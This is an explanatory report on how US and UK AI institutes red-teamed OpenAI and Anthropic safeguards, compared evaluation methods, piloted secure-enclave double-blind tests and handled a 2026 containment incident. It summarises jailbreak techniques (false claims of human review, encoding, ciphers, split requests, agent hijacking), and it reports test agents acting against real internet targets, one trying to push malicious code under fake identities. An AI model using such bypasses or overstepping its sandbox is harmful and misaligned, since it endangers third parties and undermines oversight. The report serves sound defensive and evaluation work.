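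CAISI studied ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can browse websites and use a computer on a person's behalf. It had early access to learn how the system worked, then attacked the product after release. CAISI found two flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to attackers because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. It then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, and the combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the problem within one business day.

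UK AISI's work with OpenAI dealt with a different danger, biological misuse. From May to August, its staff attacked the safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. They met OpenAI's teams roughly once a week and sent more than a dozen detailed reports. Some reports led OpenAI to change the product, others to enforce its rules better or train its filters further. For instance, the testers found set-ups in which harmful material could pass in or out without triggering any check.

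The testers had far better access than an ordinary attacker. OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes, versions of the models with some safeguards removed, and the written reasoning of the AI system that monitors conversations. It also stopped its systems from banning their accounts. This access helped them find flaws faster, but a real attacker would have had much more trouble finding some of them. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards were substantially stronger by the end. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so someone developing one would probably lose their account before finishing.

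Both institutes tested Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, a set of filters that detect and block jailbreaks. They tried several versions before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers could get past an early filter by falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the material. Anthropic patched this flaw. Another attack encoded harmful conversations so that the filters missed them. A patch would have stopped only that version of the attack, so Anthropic redesigned its safeguards. Testers also hid requests in ciphers or split them into harmless-looking pieces, which led to improvements in detection. They also built an automated system for refining attacks, and Anthropic was still using its results to strengthen the filters when it published the account.

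Anthropic let the testers see the filters' internal scores, so they could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to success. It also provided versions of its models with no protection, full protection and stages in between, so the testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then adapt it to each added layer. This access was much deeper than what UK AISI seems to have had for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet a year earlier.

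It isn't clear how closely the two institutes worked together. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's evaluations as completed "in partnership with" UK AISI. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls the collaboration with CAISI successful. But OpenAI's account describes two separate projects, on different risks and with different teams. Anthropic refers to its "respective agreements" with the institutes and doesn't say which institute found which flaw. The institutes therefore seem to have worked in parallel on the OpenAI projects. They may have worked together more closely on the Anthropic tests, since both were attacking the same filters, but there is little public evidence either way.

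### New names and new mandates

Both institutes had dropped "Safety" from their names by the time the companies published these accounts in September 2025, and CAISI's mandate had changed too. President Trump's AI Action Plan told it to work with leading American developers to protect businesses from AI security risks. Finding flaws in ChatGPT Agent suited that task well, which may help explain why the partnership continued under an administration with little enthusiasm for the language of AI safety.

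The two governments renewed the partnership that month as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal, which also covers nuclear energy and quantum computing. The White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025) announced that the deal "strengthens and refocuses" cooperation between the institutes. They would work on measurement and standards, try to understand the most advanced models better, and exchange staff. The passage on the institutes is vaguer than the 2024 note because it leaves out joint tests and the sharing of results, though work to understand advanced models could still include joint tests.

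The technology deal, which included AI testing, was also tied to trade. The governments had agreed that it would take effect alongside progress on a wider economic agreement. The United States suspended the deal in December 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses ‘historic’ technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025) reported that British rules on food and industrial goods had frustrated American officials.

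The institutes could still rely on their earlier arrangement, because the 2025 text was not intended to affect existing agreements. They were still working together in July 2026, when they tested the Chinese model Kimi K3. The relationship between their staff seems to have been stronger than the political deal around it, but two months later the White House still asked developers to withhold new models from the British.

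### Which promises did they keep?

The governments promised only to try, so "kept" here means they did what the published note describes. Where there is "no public evidence", something may still have happened.

| Promise in the 2024 note | Public evidence | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Develop a shared approach to evaluation | Common software and a similar way of running models, but mostly different tasks | Partly kept |
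| Jointly test at least one public model | Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026 | Kept |
| Collaborate on technical research | A joint paper on attacks against AI agents | Kept |
| Explore staff exchanges | The governments repeated the plan in 2025, but there is no known exchange | No public evidence |
| Share information across their activities | Joint reports on two unreleased models, but unknown limits | Partly kept |
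| Build similar partnerships with other countries | British agreements with Canada and Australia, and the Network | Kept, mostly by Britain |
| Work on international testing standards | Shared guidance through the Network | Partly kept |

The promise of a joint test on a public model is the easiest to judge, and the institutes met it within eight months through an exercise with Singapore on Llama 3.1 405B. They also did the more difficult work of testing Claude and o1 before release, though those tests don't count towards the promise.

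As part of the research they promised, CAISI and UK AISI also worked with the security company Gray Swan and several developers on a paper about a public competition to hijack AI agents. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts against 13 frontier models, and every model failed at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. An institute with little time could therefore start with attacks that have already beaten a robust model.

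It is harder to judge whether the institutes kept their commitment to a shared approach to evaluation. The American institute's use of Inspect is good evidence of shared infrastructure, and the 2024 reports show that both institutes ran the models in a common way. They kept different tasks, but this also kept their results independent, so rating the commitment "partly kept" may be a little harsh. By 2025 they were publishing so little about their methods that it is difficult to tell whether those methods had become more similar.

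Britain has done the most visible work on partnerships with other countries. It announced one with Canada in May 2024, a month after the American memorandum, and renewed it in October 2026. Sensitive reports can now travel through the channels of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance that also includes the United States, Australia and New Zealand. But The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* says Britain and Canada are still "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The Australian agreement of May 2026 also "opens the door" to exchanges, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. On the American side, the clearest evidence of work with other countries is membership of the Network. The Network's testing guidance is also the best evidence of progress on the promise on standards, but institutes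 may ignore it, so it is still some way short of an international standard.

Information sharing matters most and is the hardest part for outsiders to check. The institutes clearly discussed their findings on Claude and o1 before publishing them together. They may also have exchanged the unpublished British biology results, or a contract may have prevented them from doing so; the public note would be consistent with either. The note would also have given Britain no grounds to complain about the White House's request in September 2026, because it covers information an institute already has and does not promise access to a model.

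## Can results from different institutes be compared?

Two institutes can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores purely because they ran the test differently. This happened in the Network's first joint exercise, a practice run on Llama 3.1 405B in autumn 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the model a well-known set of school maths problems. It scored 96.4 percent in the American test, 94.8 in the British and 89.9 in the Singaporean. All three institutes first showed the model eight worked examples, and the Americans and Singaporeans used the same eight.

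The institutes swapped code and logs and read the transcripts together. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) traced the gap to two causes. One was parsing, in which a program extracts the final answer from the model's text. If the program extracts the wrong part, a correct answer is marked wrong. The other was the limit on tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. If the limit is too low, the model runs out of space before it reaches an answer. After the fixes, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

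On a reading test that included some unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 when tested by the American institute, 77.5 by the Singaporean and 73.3 by the British. Nobody had made a mistake this time, but the Americans had spent longer on their instructions and told the model to reason step by step, while the others kept theirs basic. Both kinds of score are useful if readers know how much effort went into eliciting each.

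Only the Americans ran the third test, which covered 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were all in English, which may have lowered the model's scores in the other languages.

The institutes concluded that they should settle more of the method before testing, and discussed registering their plans in advance. They also found it helpful to report a range of scores from different prompts.

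### What to fix and what to report

The table lists the main reasons scores differ. The remedies draw largely on the 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and on the joint exercises.

| Source of difference | Effect on the score | How to fix or report it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Detailed instructions or worked examples can raise it | Use identical text, or let each institute tune its own and publish every version it tried |
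| Tools | A model without a suitable tool wastes effort on workarounds | Give it the same tools on the same practice computer, and log every failed call |
| Number of attempts | More tries make at least one success likelier | Agree on the number, and on whether to report the average or any success |
| Token limit | A low limit cuts off work in progress | Set it above the point where extra tokens stop helping, and report how often the model reached it |
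| Language | Translation can change a request's meaning | Use one checked translation, and report each language separately |
| Model version | An update or a compressed copy may behave differently | Record the exact version, the company hosting it and the date |
| Grader | Some markers are more lenient | Use the same marker and criteria, and have people re-mark a sample |

The guide recommends always scoring answers the same way but is more flexible about prompts. If the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best, a prompt that suits one model may be unfair to another. Two institutes testing the same model have less reason to use different prompts, unless they want to see how much the prompt affects the results.

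It can be hard to ensure that two institutes test the same version of a model. Hosting companies can run the same open-weight model at different levels of numerical precision, or let it read different amounts of text, and this can change its abilities. Closed models also change over time. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warned in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit's conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model and the software around it. If one institute tests a model in March and another in April, they may have tested different systems under the same name.

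Some randomness will remain whatever the institutes agree on. Testers can lower a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how varied its word choices are, but even at zero the model's answers can change from run to run because of how the host processes requests.

### The multilingual exercise, early 2025

The Network's second exercise dealt with language and grading. Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reported that the members translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks. Singapore ran the tests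 in all ten languages. A third AI model marked the answers as acceptable or unacceptable, and then people who knew each language marked them again.

Human graders judged an average of 85 percent of one model's answers acceptable, and 74 percent of the other's. Results in the other languages were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Jailbreak results differed more between languages. In the Japanese institute's own run, attacks that insert hostile instructions into a prompt succeeded against one model 64 percent of the time in Japanese and 26 percent in English.

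The AI marker's judgments differed from people's on more than 5 percent of answers in six of the ten languages, including 19 percent in Japanese and 15 percent in Telugu. In one set of 400 answers for which the Japanese team published details, people judged 81 unacceptable, but the AI marker flagged only 41 of those. It therefore passed 90 percent of the answers, while people passed 80 percent. Two institutes could publish scores ten points apart for the same transcripts if one used the AI marker and the other used people. Across the exercise, the marker's most common mistake was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

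The human marks weren't fully reliable either. Four Korean reviewers disagreed on several answers, and some changed their minds on a second reading. Local law mattered too. One copyright prompt used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Canadian team pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Translation into Malay changed a request to "forge" handwriting into a request to "copy" it, which sounds much more innocent.

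Vij and colleagues recommended adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, and agreeing in advance on how to mark borderline answers. The annotators could see the AI marker's verdicts, which may have influenced their own. The Japanese team suggested hiding the verdicts, and the organisers of the next exercise kept them on a separate sheet.

Britain led a smaller part of the exercise on cybersecurity, with some American input. It ran Mistral Large on 40 hacking challenges and on 13,000 prompts from a French benchmark, with ten attempts at each. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand and used Inspect, the British testing software. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reported that this made the review faster than in the first exercise.

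### The exercise on agents, July 2025

The Network's third and largest exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a command line to carry out a task over many steps. The same nine members took part. The United States was not among them, although the testers used an American version of one benchmark. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) divides the results into two strands.

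Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages (the earlier ten without Cantonese and Malay, plus Hindi). The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to send a stolen password didn't actually send it. Human markers passed the larger model on 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one on 23 percent. The two AI markers did worse than in the earlier exercise. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human markers on 15 to 36 percent of tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent.

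A "pass" also covered several things. If a request was malicious, the agent had to refuse it. If the request was harmless but a file contained hidden malicious instructions, the agent had to ignore those instructions and continue the task. The French team thought a single pass rate across different tasks was extremely difficult to interpret, and wanted a separate score for each kind of task.

An agent can score better on a safety test because it is less competent. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions succeeded less often in Farsi than in English, but in Farsi the agents also failed more often to use their tools, and they often left harmful tasks half finished. The team suspected that the agents were less competent in Farsi, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

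Britain led the cybersecurity strand. The British, Australian and EU teams ran two open-weight models, called E and F in the report, on two sets of hacking challenges. They gave each model ten attempts at every task, then changed one setting at a time.

The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard prompt, Model E solved about 68 percent of the easier challenges and 11 percent of the harder ones, while Model F solved about 57 and 8 percent. Two institutes using different sets would give very different impressions of either model's hacking ability. Changing the prompt or removing a single tool had no statistically significant effect, though removing the Python tool made the models use far more tokens on the easier set.

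Temperature affected only Model E. On the easier set, its average score fell by 39 percent as the testers raised the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15. (The report's closing summary swaps the two models' names on this point.) Model F had other settings that restricted its choice of words, which probably kept temperature from affecting it. If two institutes agree on a temperature but leave such settings at different defaults, they aren't testing the model under the same conditions.

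Doubling Model E's limit of 2.5 million tokens barely improved its score, even though it had hit that limit on about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the harder challenges, because it kept repeating unsuccessful approaches. Seah and colleagues cautioned that this result may not hold for more capable models. UK AISI warned in July 2026 that low budgets can understate cyber risk, which suggests that institutes should check the limit again for each new generation of models.

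Some failures had little to do with the models. The instructions for one task named the file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of problems with the practice computer in 13 percent of Model E's failures and 40 percent of Model F's. A better model might have worked around many of these problems, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do. The report recommends checking that every task is solvable before testing starts and considering whether to exclude faulty tasks from the results.

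### The Network's new name and shared guidance

No fourth exercise seems to have followed. Members met in San Diego in December 2025 and changed the group's name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* also announced that Britain would coordinate the Network. As of July 2026 its ten members were the United States and the nine that took part in the agents exercise, and China had still not joined.

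The new name suits a group that spends most of its time on methods. It may also have been easier for the Americans to support, since their institute had already dropped "safety" from its name. NIST (2026) said that the agreement reached in San Diego reflected much of CAISI's work, and that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the Network.

The members published eight points of consensus in February 2026, in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Several would make results easier to compare. For example, testers should describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, and report each evaluation separately. The members couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be. A common template would make it easier to spot settings that a report leaves out.

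The fuller guide followed in July, when the Network met in Seoul. It builds on an American draft and calls for testers to record the code version, the settings and complete logs, including those of any AI marker. These records would let a second institute look for the kind of parsing error that lowered Singapore's first score.

But the guide covers only automated tests that use existing questions. It leaves out tests of agents, attacks on safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, as the Australian Department of Industry's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) notes. These are a large part of what safety institutes do, and agents are harder to test consistently. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that each step from a model to a system to several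 agents adds sources of variance.

The Network plans to focus particularly on agents in its next guidance. Some members have published their own answers to the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Canada argued for as much transparency as possible about methods, except where details would help with misuse or spoil a test. France advised institutes with little money to start with light tests and run deeper ones only if they find something.

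### What shared software does

Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot do much of the routine work of an evaluation, such as sending tasks to a model, handling errors and recording what happened in a consistent format. They also let testers replace one part, such as the model or the scoring method, without rewriting the rest. Institutes that both use Inspect can run each other's tasks, and they can read each other's logs without writing software to translate them.

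Shanghai AI Lab, a Chinese research institute, has also used Inspect, so it could exchange tasks and logs with British testers fairly easily if both sides wanted to. Using the same free software doesn't give either side access to the other's models, questions or results.

Shared software also leaves most of the choices in the earlier table to the tester. Two teams can run the same Inspect task with different prompts, token limits or AI markers and get different scores. The software can't determine whether a translation is natural or an answer is harmful. It also doesn't correct a badly written task, so all the teams in the agents exercise would have met the wrong file name. To reproduce a result, an institute needs the other's complete settings and the exact version of the task, as well as the software.

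### An example: 20 successes against 26

Suppose institutes A and B each run 40 independent tasks on the same model, drawn from the same large pool. A records 20 successes, or 50 percent, and B records 26, or 65 percent. The difference is 15 percentage points, and its 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50/40 + 0.65 × 0.35/40) ≈ 0.21, or 21 points.

The real difference between the two set-ups could plausibly lie anywhere from 6 points in A's favour to 36 points in B's. The results therefore don't establish whether the institutes agree, because they are consistent with both no difference and a gap of 30 points. At these success rates, each institute would need about 82 tasks for a 15-point difference to exceed the margin of error, and about 170 for a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference of that size.

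A cheaper improvement is for both institutes to run the same 40 tasks and compare the results task by task. With separate sets, B may just have drawn more of the easy tasks. When both use the same set, only the tasks that one institute's run solved and the other's failed help show which set-up gets more out of the model.

If neither set-up were better, each split result would be equally likely to favour either one. The table shows three ways the totals could still come to 20 and 26.

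| Solved only in A's run | Solved only in B's run | Chance of a split at least this uneven if neither set-up is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 3% |
| 2 | 8 | 11% |
| 10 | 16 | 33% |

In the first case, there is fairly good evidence that B's set-up gets more out of the model, even though the totals are the same as before. In the last case, the two runs often disagree, but the difference in their totals could easily be luck. The institutes couldn't tell these cases apart using only the totals.

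Pairing also shows the testers where to look. In the first case, they have only six pairs of transcripts to read. If A's runs in those pairs all stopped at the token limit, they have probably found the cause, and A can raise the limit and rerun them.

One attempt per task would still leave a lot to chance. In the agents exercise, Model F solved 45 of the 79 easier challenges on some attempts but not others. The institutes should therefore run each task several times and compare the average success rate on each. Ten attempts at each of 40 tasks don't count as 400 independent results, though, because attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

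The British and American institutes used mostly different tasks to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, which kept their results independent but meant that most of them could not be compared. A reasonable compromise would be for both institutes to run a shared core of tasks, so they can check their set-ups against each other, and for each to add its own private tasks.

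## How can a model be tested abroad without exposing its secrets or the tests?

When an institute sends private tasks to a closed model through the developer's API, the tasks arrive in plain text on the developer's computers. If the institute asks for the model's weights instead, the developer has to trust a foreign institute with its most valuable file, which could be stolen if someone broke into the institute. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, every evaluation of a closed model used to require one side or the other to take this kind of risk. OpenMined is an American nonprofit that writes software to avoid both risks.

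### What each side wants to hide

Developers guard a model's weights because they are expensive to produce, contain trade secrets and could be dangerous in the wrong hands (Trask, Messing and colleagues, *Double Blind Evals*, 2026). They also guard their training methods and the code that runs the model. Test scores for unreleased models are secret too.

Institutes have their own reasons to keep tests secret. A good test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon has to cover the steps where amateurs usually fail, so the questions and marking scheme would be useful to an amateur. Some tests also draw on classified information. UK AISI argued in 2024 that state testers can build national-security knowledge into their evaluations, which private testers generally can't do.

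A leaked test also stops working. Trask and colleagues cite research from 2024 that found strong evidence of leaked test data in the training of roughly half of the 31 models it examined. This can happen by accident, for example if a company logs a tester's prompts and later trains on the log. A model that learns the answers to a hacking test will seem more dangerous than it is. It is worse if the developer trains the model to refuse the exact requests in a safeguard test, because the model will then seem safer than it is.

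In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI. Scale's head of policy said governments need their own tests because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has run DualChem on about 30 frontier models. If it tested the closed models through their ordinary APIs, several developers have already received the questions.

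Testers usually protect their questions with contracts and "zero-logging" rules, under which the developer agrees not to store what they send. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that such measures have long kept outside tests confidential. They work at Google, so they are well placed to know its practice, but an institute cannot easily check that a company deleted everything, and would find a breach even harder to prove in another country.

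### Four levels of access

| Access | What the tester can find out | What could leak | Does it work across a border? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | How the released model behaves with its safeguards on | Test questions, to the developer | Usually, if the company serves that country |
| API with safeguards reduced | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse, often before release | Test questions; dangerous answers; the abilities of an unreleased model | Yes, if the developer agrees and its government doesn't object |
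| Fuller information about the model | How the developer trained and protected it, and where to look for problems | Training methods; weak points in the safeguards | Partly, through visits, summaries and confidentiality agreements |
| Weights on a controlled machine | Nearly everything above, plus what happens inside the model as it works | The model itself | Rarely |

Anyone with a public account can do the least intrusive kind of testing. Brundage and colleagues observed that most outside assessments still rely on public products and information, and considered such assessments valuable but insufficient. With this access, an institute can measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but it can't test the model before release or find out what the model could do if it didn't refuse.

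An API with reduced safeguards solves much of that problem, and it works across borders. In July 2026 UK AISI was testing two American models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with the companies' filters against cyber misuse switched off. The weights stayed with the developers. But the developer still receives every question, and anyone who steals the tester's login can use a model without its usual protections.

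Knowing more about a model helps testers decide what to test. For instance, if they know that a developer trained it heavily on hacking exercises, they can prepare harder ones. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to see the model's internal workings, training processes, records of decisions and use of computing power, and to interview staff. To limit leaks, they suggest showing the most sensitive material to only a few auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. An AI system could also summarise material too sensitive to share directly. A foreign institute could send two people to California on those terms, but its other staff would have to rely on their account of what they saw.

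The same paper ranks audits on four levels of assurance. It puts the best current practice at the lowest level and describes the top two as technically and organisationally out of reach for now. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. An institute therefore has to take some of a developer's claims on trust, even when it has good access.

Testers who have a model's weights can record its internal activity, alter that activity to see how the behaviour changes, and read the exact probability of each possible next word. They can also rerun a test under identical conditions. Trask and colleagues report that some evaluators get such access for high-stakes work, but these are mostly people with close ties to the developer, such as its own employees. The researchers knew of no outside tester who had received a readable copy of a frontier model's weights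 just to keep a test secret. Sending weights abroad may also require a licence under export-control law.

The developer could instead keep the weights on a machine in its own building and let the testers use it there. That protects the model but again puts the tests on the developer's computer. To protect both, the machine has to prevent the developer from reading the tests.

### How a secure enclave works

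A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the owner of the computer can't read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip at the factory, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates for its chips, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

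Trask and colleagues explain the idea with the example of two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a short program that takes two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. The enclave loads the program and signs a hash of it, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Both millionaires check the hash before sending their balances in encrypted form, and each learns only who is richer.

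In an AI evaluation, the two secrets are the weights and the test questions. The procedure that Trask and colleagues propose goes roughly like this:

1. The developer and the institute agree on a test, and one of them rents an enclave from a cloud company. That party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
2. Each side can supply a mock version of its material, such as a fake model or invented questions, so the other can write code that fits.
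3. The enclave signs hashes of all the software it is running. Each side compares them with the values it expects, and includes a fresh random number in its request so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
4. Each side uploads its code and its secret material through an encrypted connection.
5. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can black out parts of its own, provided that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave.
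6. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the model on the questions and sends the results to whoever the two sides have chosen.
7. The enclave shuts down and destroys its temporary encryption key.

The comparison in step 3 is useful only if both sides know which software each hash identifies. The software should therefore be built from public source code that produces an identical file every time. An institute can then build its own copy, or ask someone it trusts to do so, and check whether the hash matches. Otherwise, it would know only that the enclave was running some fixed program, not which one.

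The cloud company and the chip's manufacturer would normally have to work together to break the protection, unless someone found a flaw in the design. Encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing work. The enclave can also stay in the developer's country, so an institute abroad can run its secret questions without the weights crossing a border.

A fixed list of questions is easy to run in an enclave. A cyber test in which the model needs tools, a practice network and perhaps the internet is much harder, because the enclave's software has to block most routes by which data could leave. Elicitation is also slower if both sides have to approve each change to the code.

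The institute also can't see which model the developer has loaded. The developer could upload a weaker or more cautious version than the one it plans to sell. The enclave could also hash the weights, but to compare the result with the product's weights, the institute would need a similar check on the servers that run the public service.

### What the OpenMined pilots showed

OpenMined's software, PySyft, manages the uploads, reviews and approvals. In 2024 OpenMined tried it with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI, but without real secrets. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reported that the trial used GPT-2 in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's private tests. OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and its largest version has only about 1.5 billion weights.

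The pilot took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Moving the material into the enclave, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest agreeing on what to run. If an institute needed 50 rounds of changes to get a model's best performance, and each round took as long as the pilot, the approvals and runs would take about 23 hours. The pilot also left the model's architecture, the design of its network, visible to the outside researcher. That didn't matter for GPT-2, but a developer would want to hide the architecture of a new model.

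In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced tests in which both sides had real secrets to protect. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small closed model that was already public. The prompts came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry group MLCommons, and no model had ever processed them. They covered subjects such as cyberattacks, self-harm, and chemical and biological weapons. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and judged them.

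Singapore's safety institute then ran a separate test on the same model, using private prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. The institute did not receive the closed model's weights. According to OpenMined, Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or responses in either test. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure but don't report how well the model did.

They don't give the model's size either, but it ran on a single Nvidia H100 chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the chip could hold at most 40 billion weights. Holding a trillion weights would take 25 such chips, and Trask and colleagues write that frontier models are growing beyond that size. The enclave would have to span many machines, with encrypted connections between them. The 2024 team warned that such a cluster could leak information in new ways, for example through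 the timing of messages between chips.

The testers also had to trust Google more than the full procedure would require. Rewriting the model's software to use only open-source parts was too much work for the project, so some of Google's code couldn't be inspected and wasn't on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders couldn't fully reproduce the enclave's operating system, because building it requires private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running.

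An enclave is supposed to protect its users from the cloud company, but in this pilot the cloud company, Google, also owned the model, wrote the hidden code and checked the signatures. The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can arrange such a test and that their lawyers will allow it. It is weaker evidence that Google could not have read the questions if it had tried hard. Singapore may accept that risk, as it has little reason to expect Google to try, but a rival government would probably want a different host and a different verifier.

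Enclaves can also have ordinary flaws. The security company Trail of Bits audited one that Meta had built so that AI could summarise WhatsApp messages without Meta reading them. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes several vulnerabilities that broke the promised privacy, all of which Meta has since patched. The auditors concluded that any input the enclave fails to measure or check can give attackers a way in. An institute with valuable test questions should probably ask for a similar outside audit before uploading them.

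CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined in March 2026, before the Google tests. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) says the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the models, data or tests must stay confidential, including for reasons of national security. The announcement doesn't mention foreign partners. It also names no developer, model or test, so the agreement shows that CAISI is interested in the method, but not yet that the method works on the models CAISI most wants to test.

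### Testing in classified facilities

An institute can't send classified questions to an ordinary commercial server. Testers have to bring the model, or a separate service that runs it, into a facility their government has approved for secret work. Anyone who sees the questions, or answers that would reveal them, needs a security clearance.

CAISI's May 2026 agreements allow this kind of testing, with help from the TRAINS Taskforce. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) describes the taskforce as a group of interagency experts. The group has no obvious place for a British or Japanese tester.

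Clearance rules would make one hard to create. The United States generally gives clearances only to its own citizens. A foreign employee with rare expertise can sometimes get limited access, but only to material the government could release to that person's country anyway. Officials can also mark a document as closed to all foreigners. The reasons are mostly practical, since a government can investigate its own citizens more thoroughly and prosecute them more easily if they leak. Even a cleared American needs a work-related reason to see a particular secret.

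Close allies can get around some of this. Britain and the United States have exchanged secret intelligence for decades, so UK AISI might receive a classified finding that the institutes of Singapore or Kenya could not. But the government that supplies a secret normally decides who else may see it, so Britain would need American permission to pass the finding to the rest of the Network. Most foreign institutes would learn only whether a model had passed or failed and would have no transcripts to check.

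An enclave might eventually help here too. The *AViD Workshop 2026* page on the website of FAR.AI, a research organisation, suggests that technical methods could let testers keep sensitive or even classified evaluations hidden from developers. But a government would first have to trust a commercial chip with its secrets, and the WhatsApp audit gives security officials good reason to hesitate. None of the OpenMined pilots used classified material.

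### The tester's own security

A developer that switches off its filters for an institute relies on the institute to contain the model. In July 2026 UK AISI failed to contain models during a routine cyber test. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of the runs AI agents acted against real people and organisations on the internet. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, lists 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

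UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a human attacker. They had not broken out of a sealed environment. The institute had made that decision about access for earlier, weaker models and did not reconsider it quickly enough. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, but agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions too.

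The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down every run within about an hour. But the behaviour had started three days earlier, and the alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up a system to watch the test itself.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened its controls on internet access, added live monitoring, and changed how it designs tests and their environments. According to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, supported these changes, and the institute could then resume most of its evaluations. Later that month UK AISI (2026) wrote that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute deserves credit for publishing so much about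 its mistake, and other testers can adopt the same fixes.

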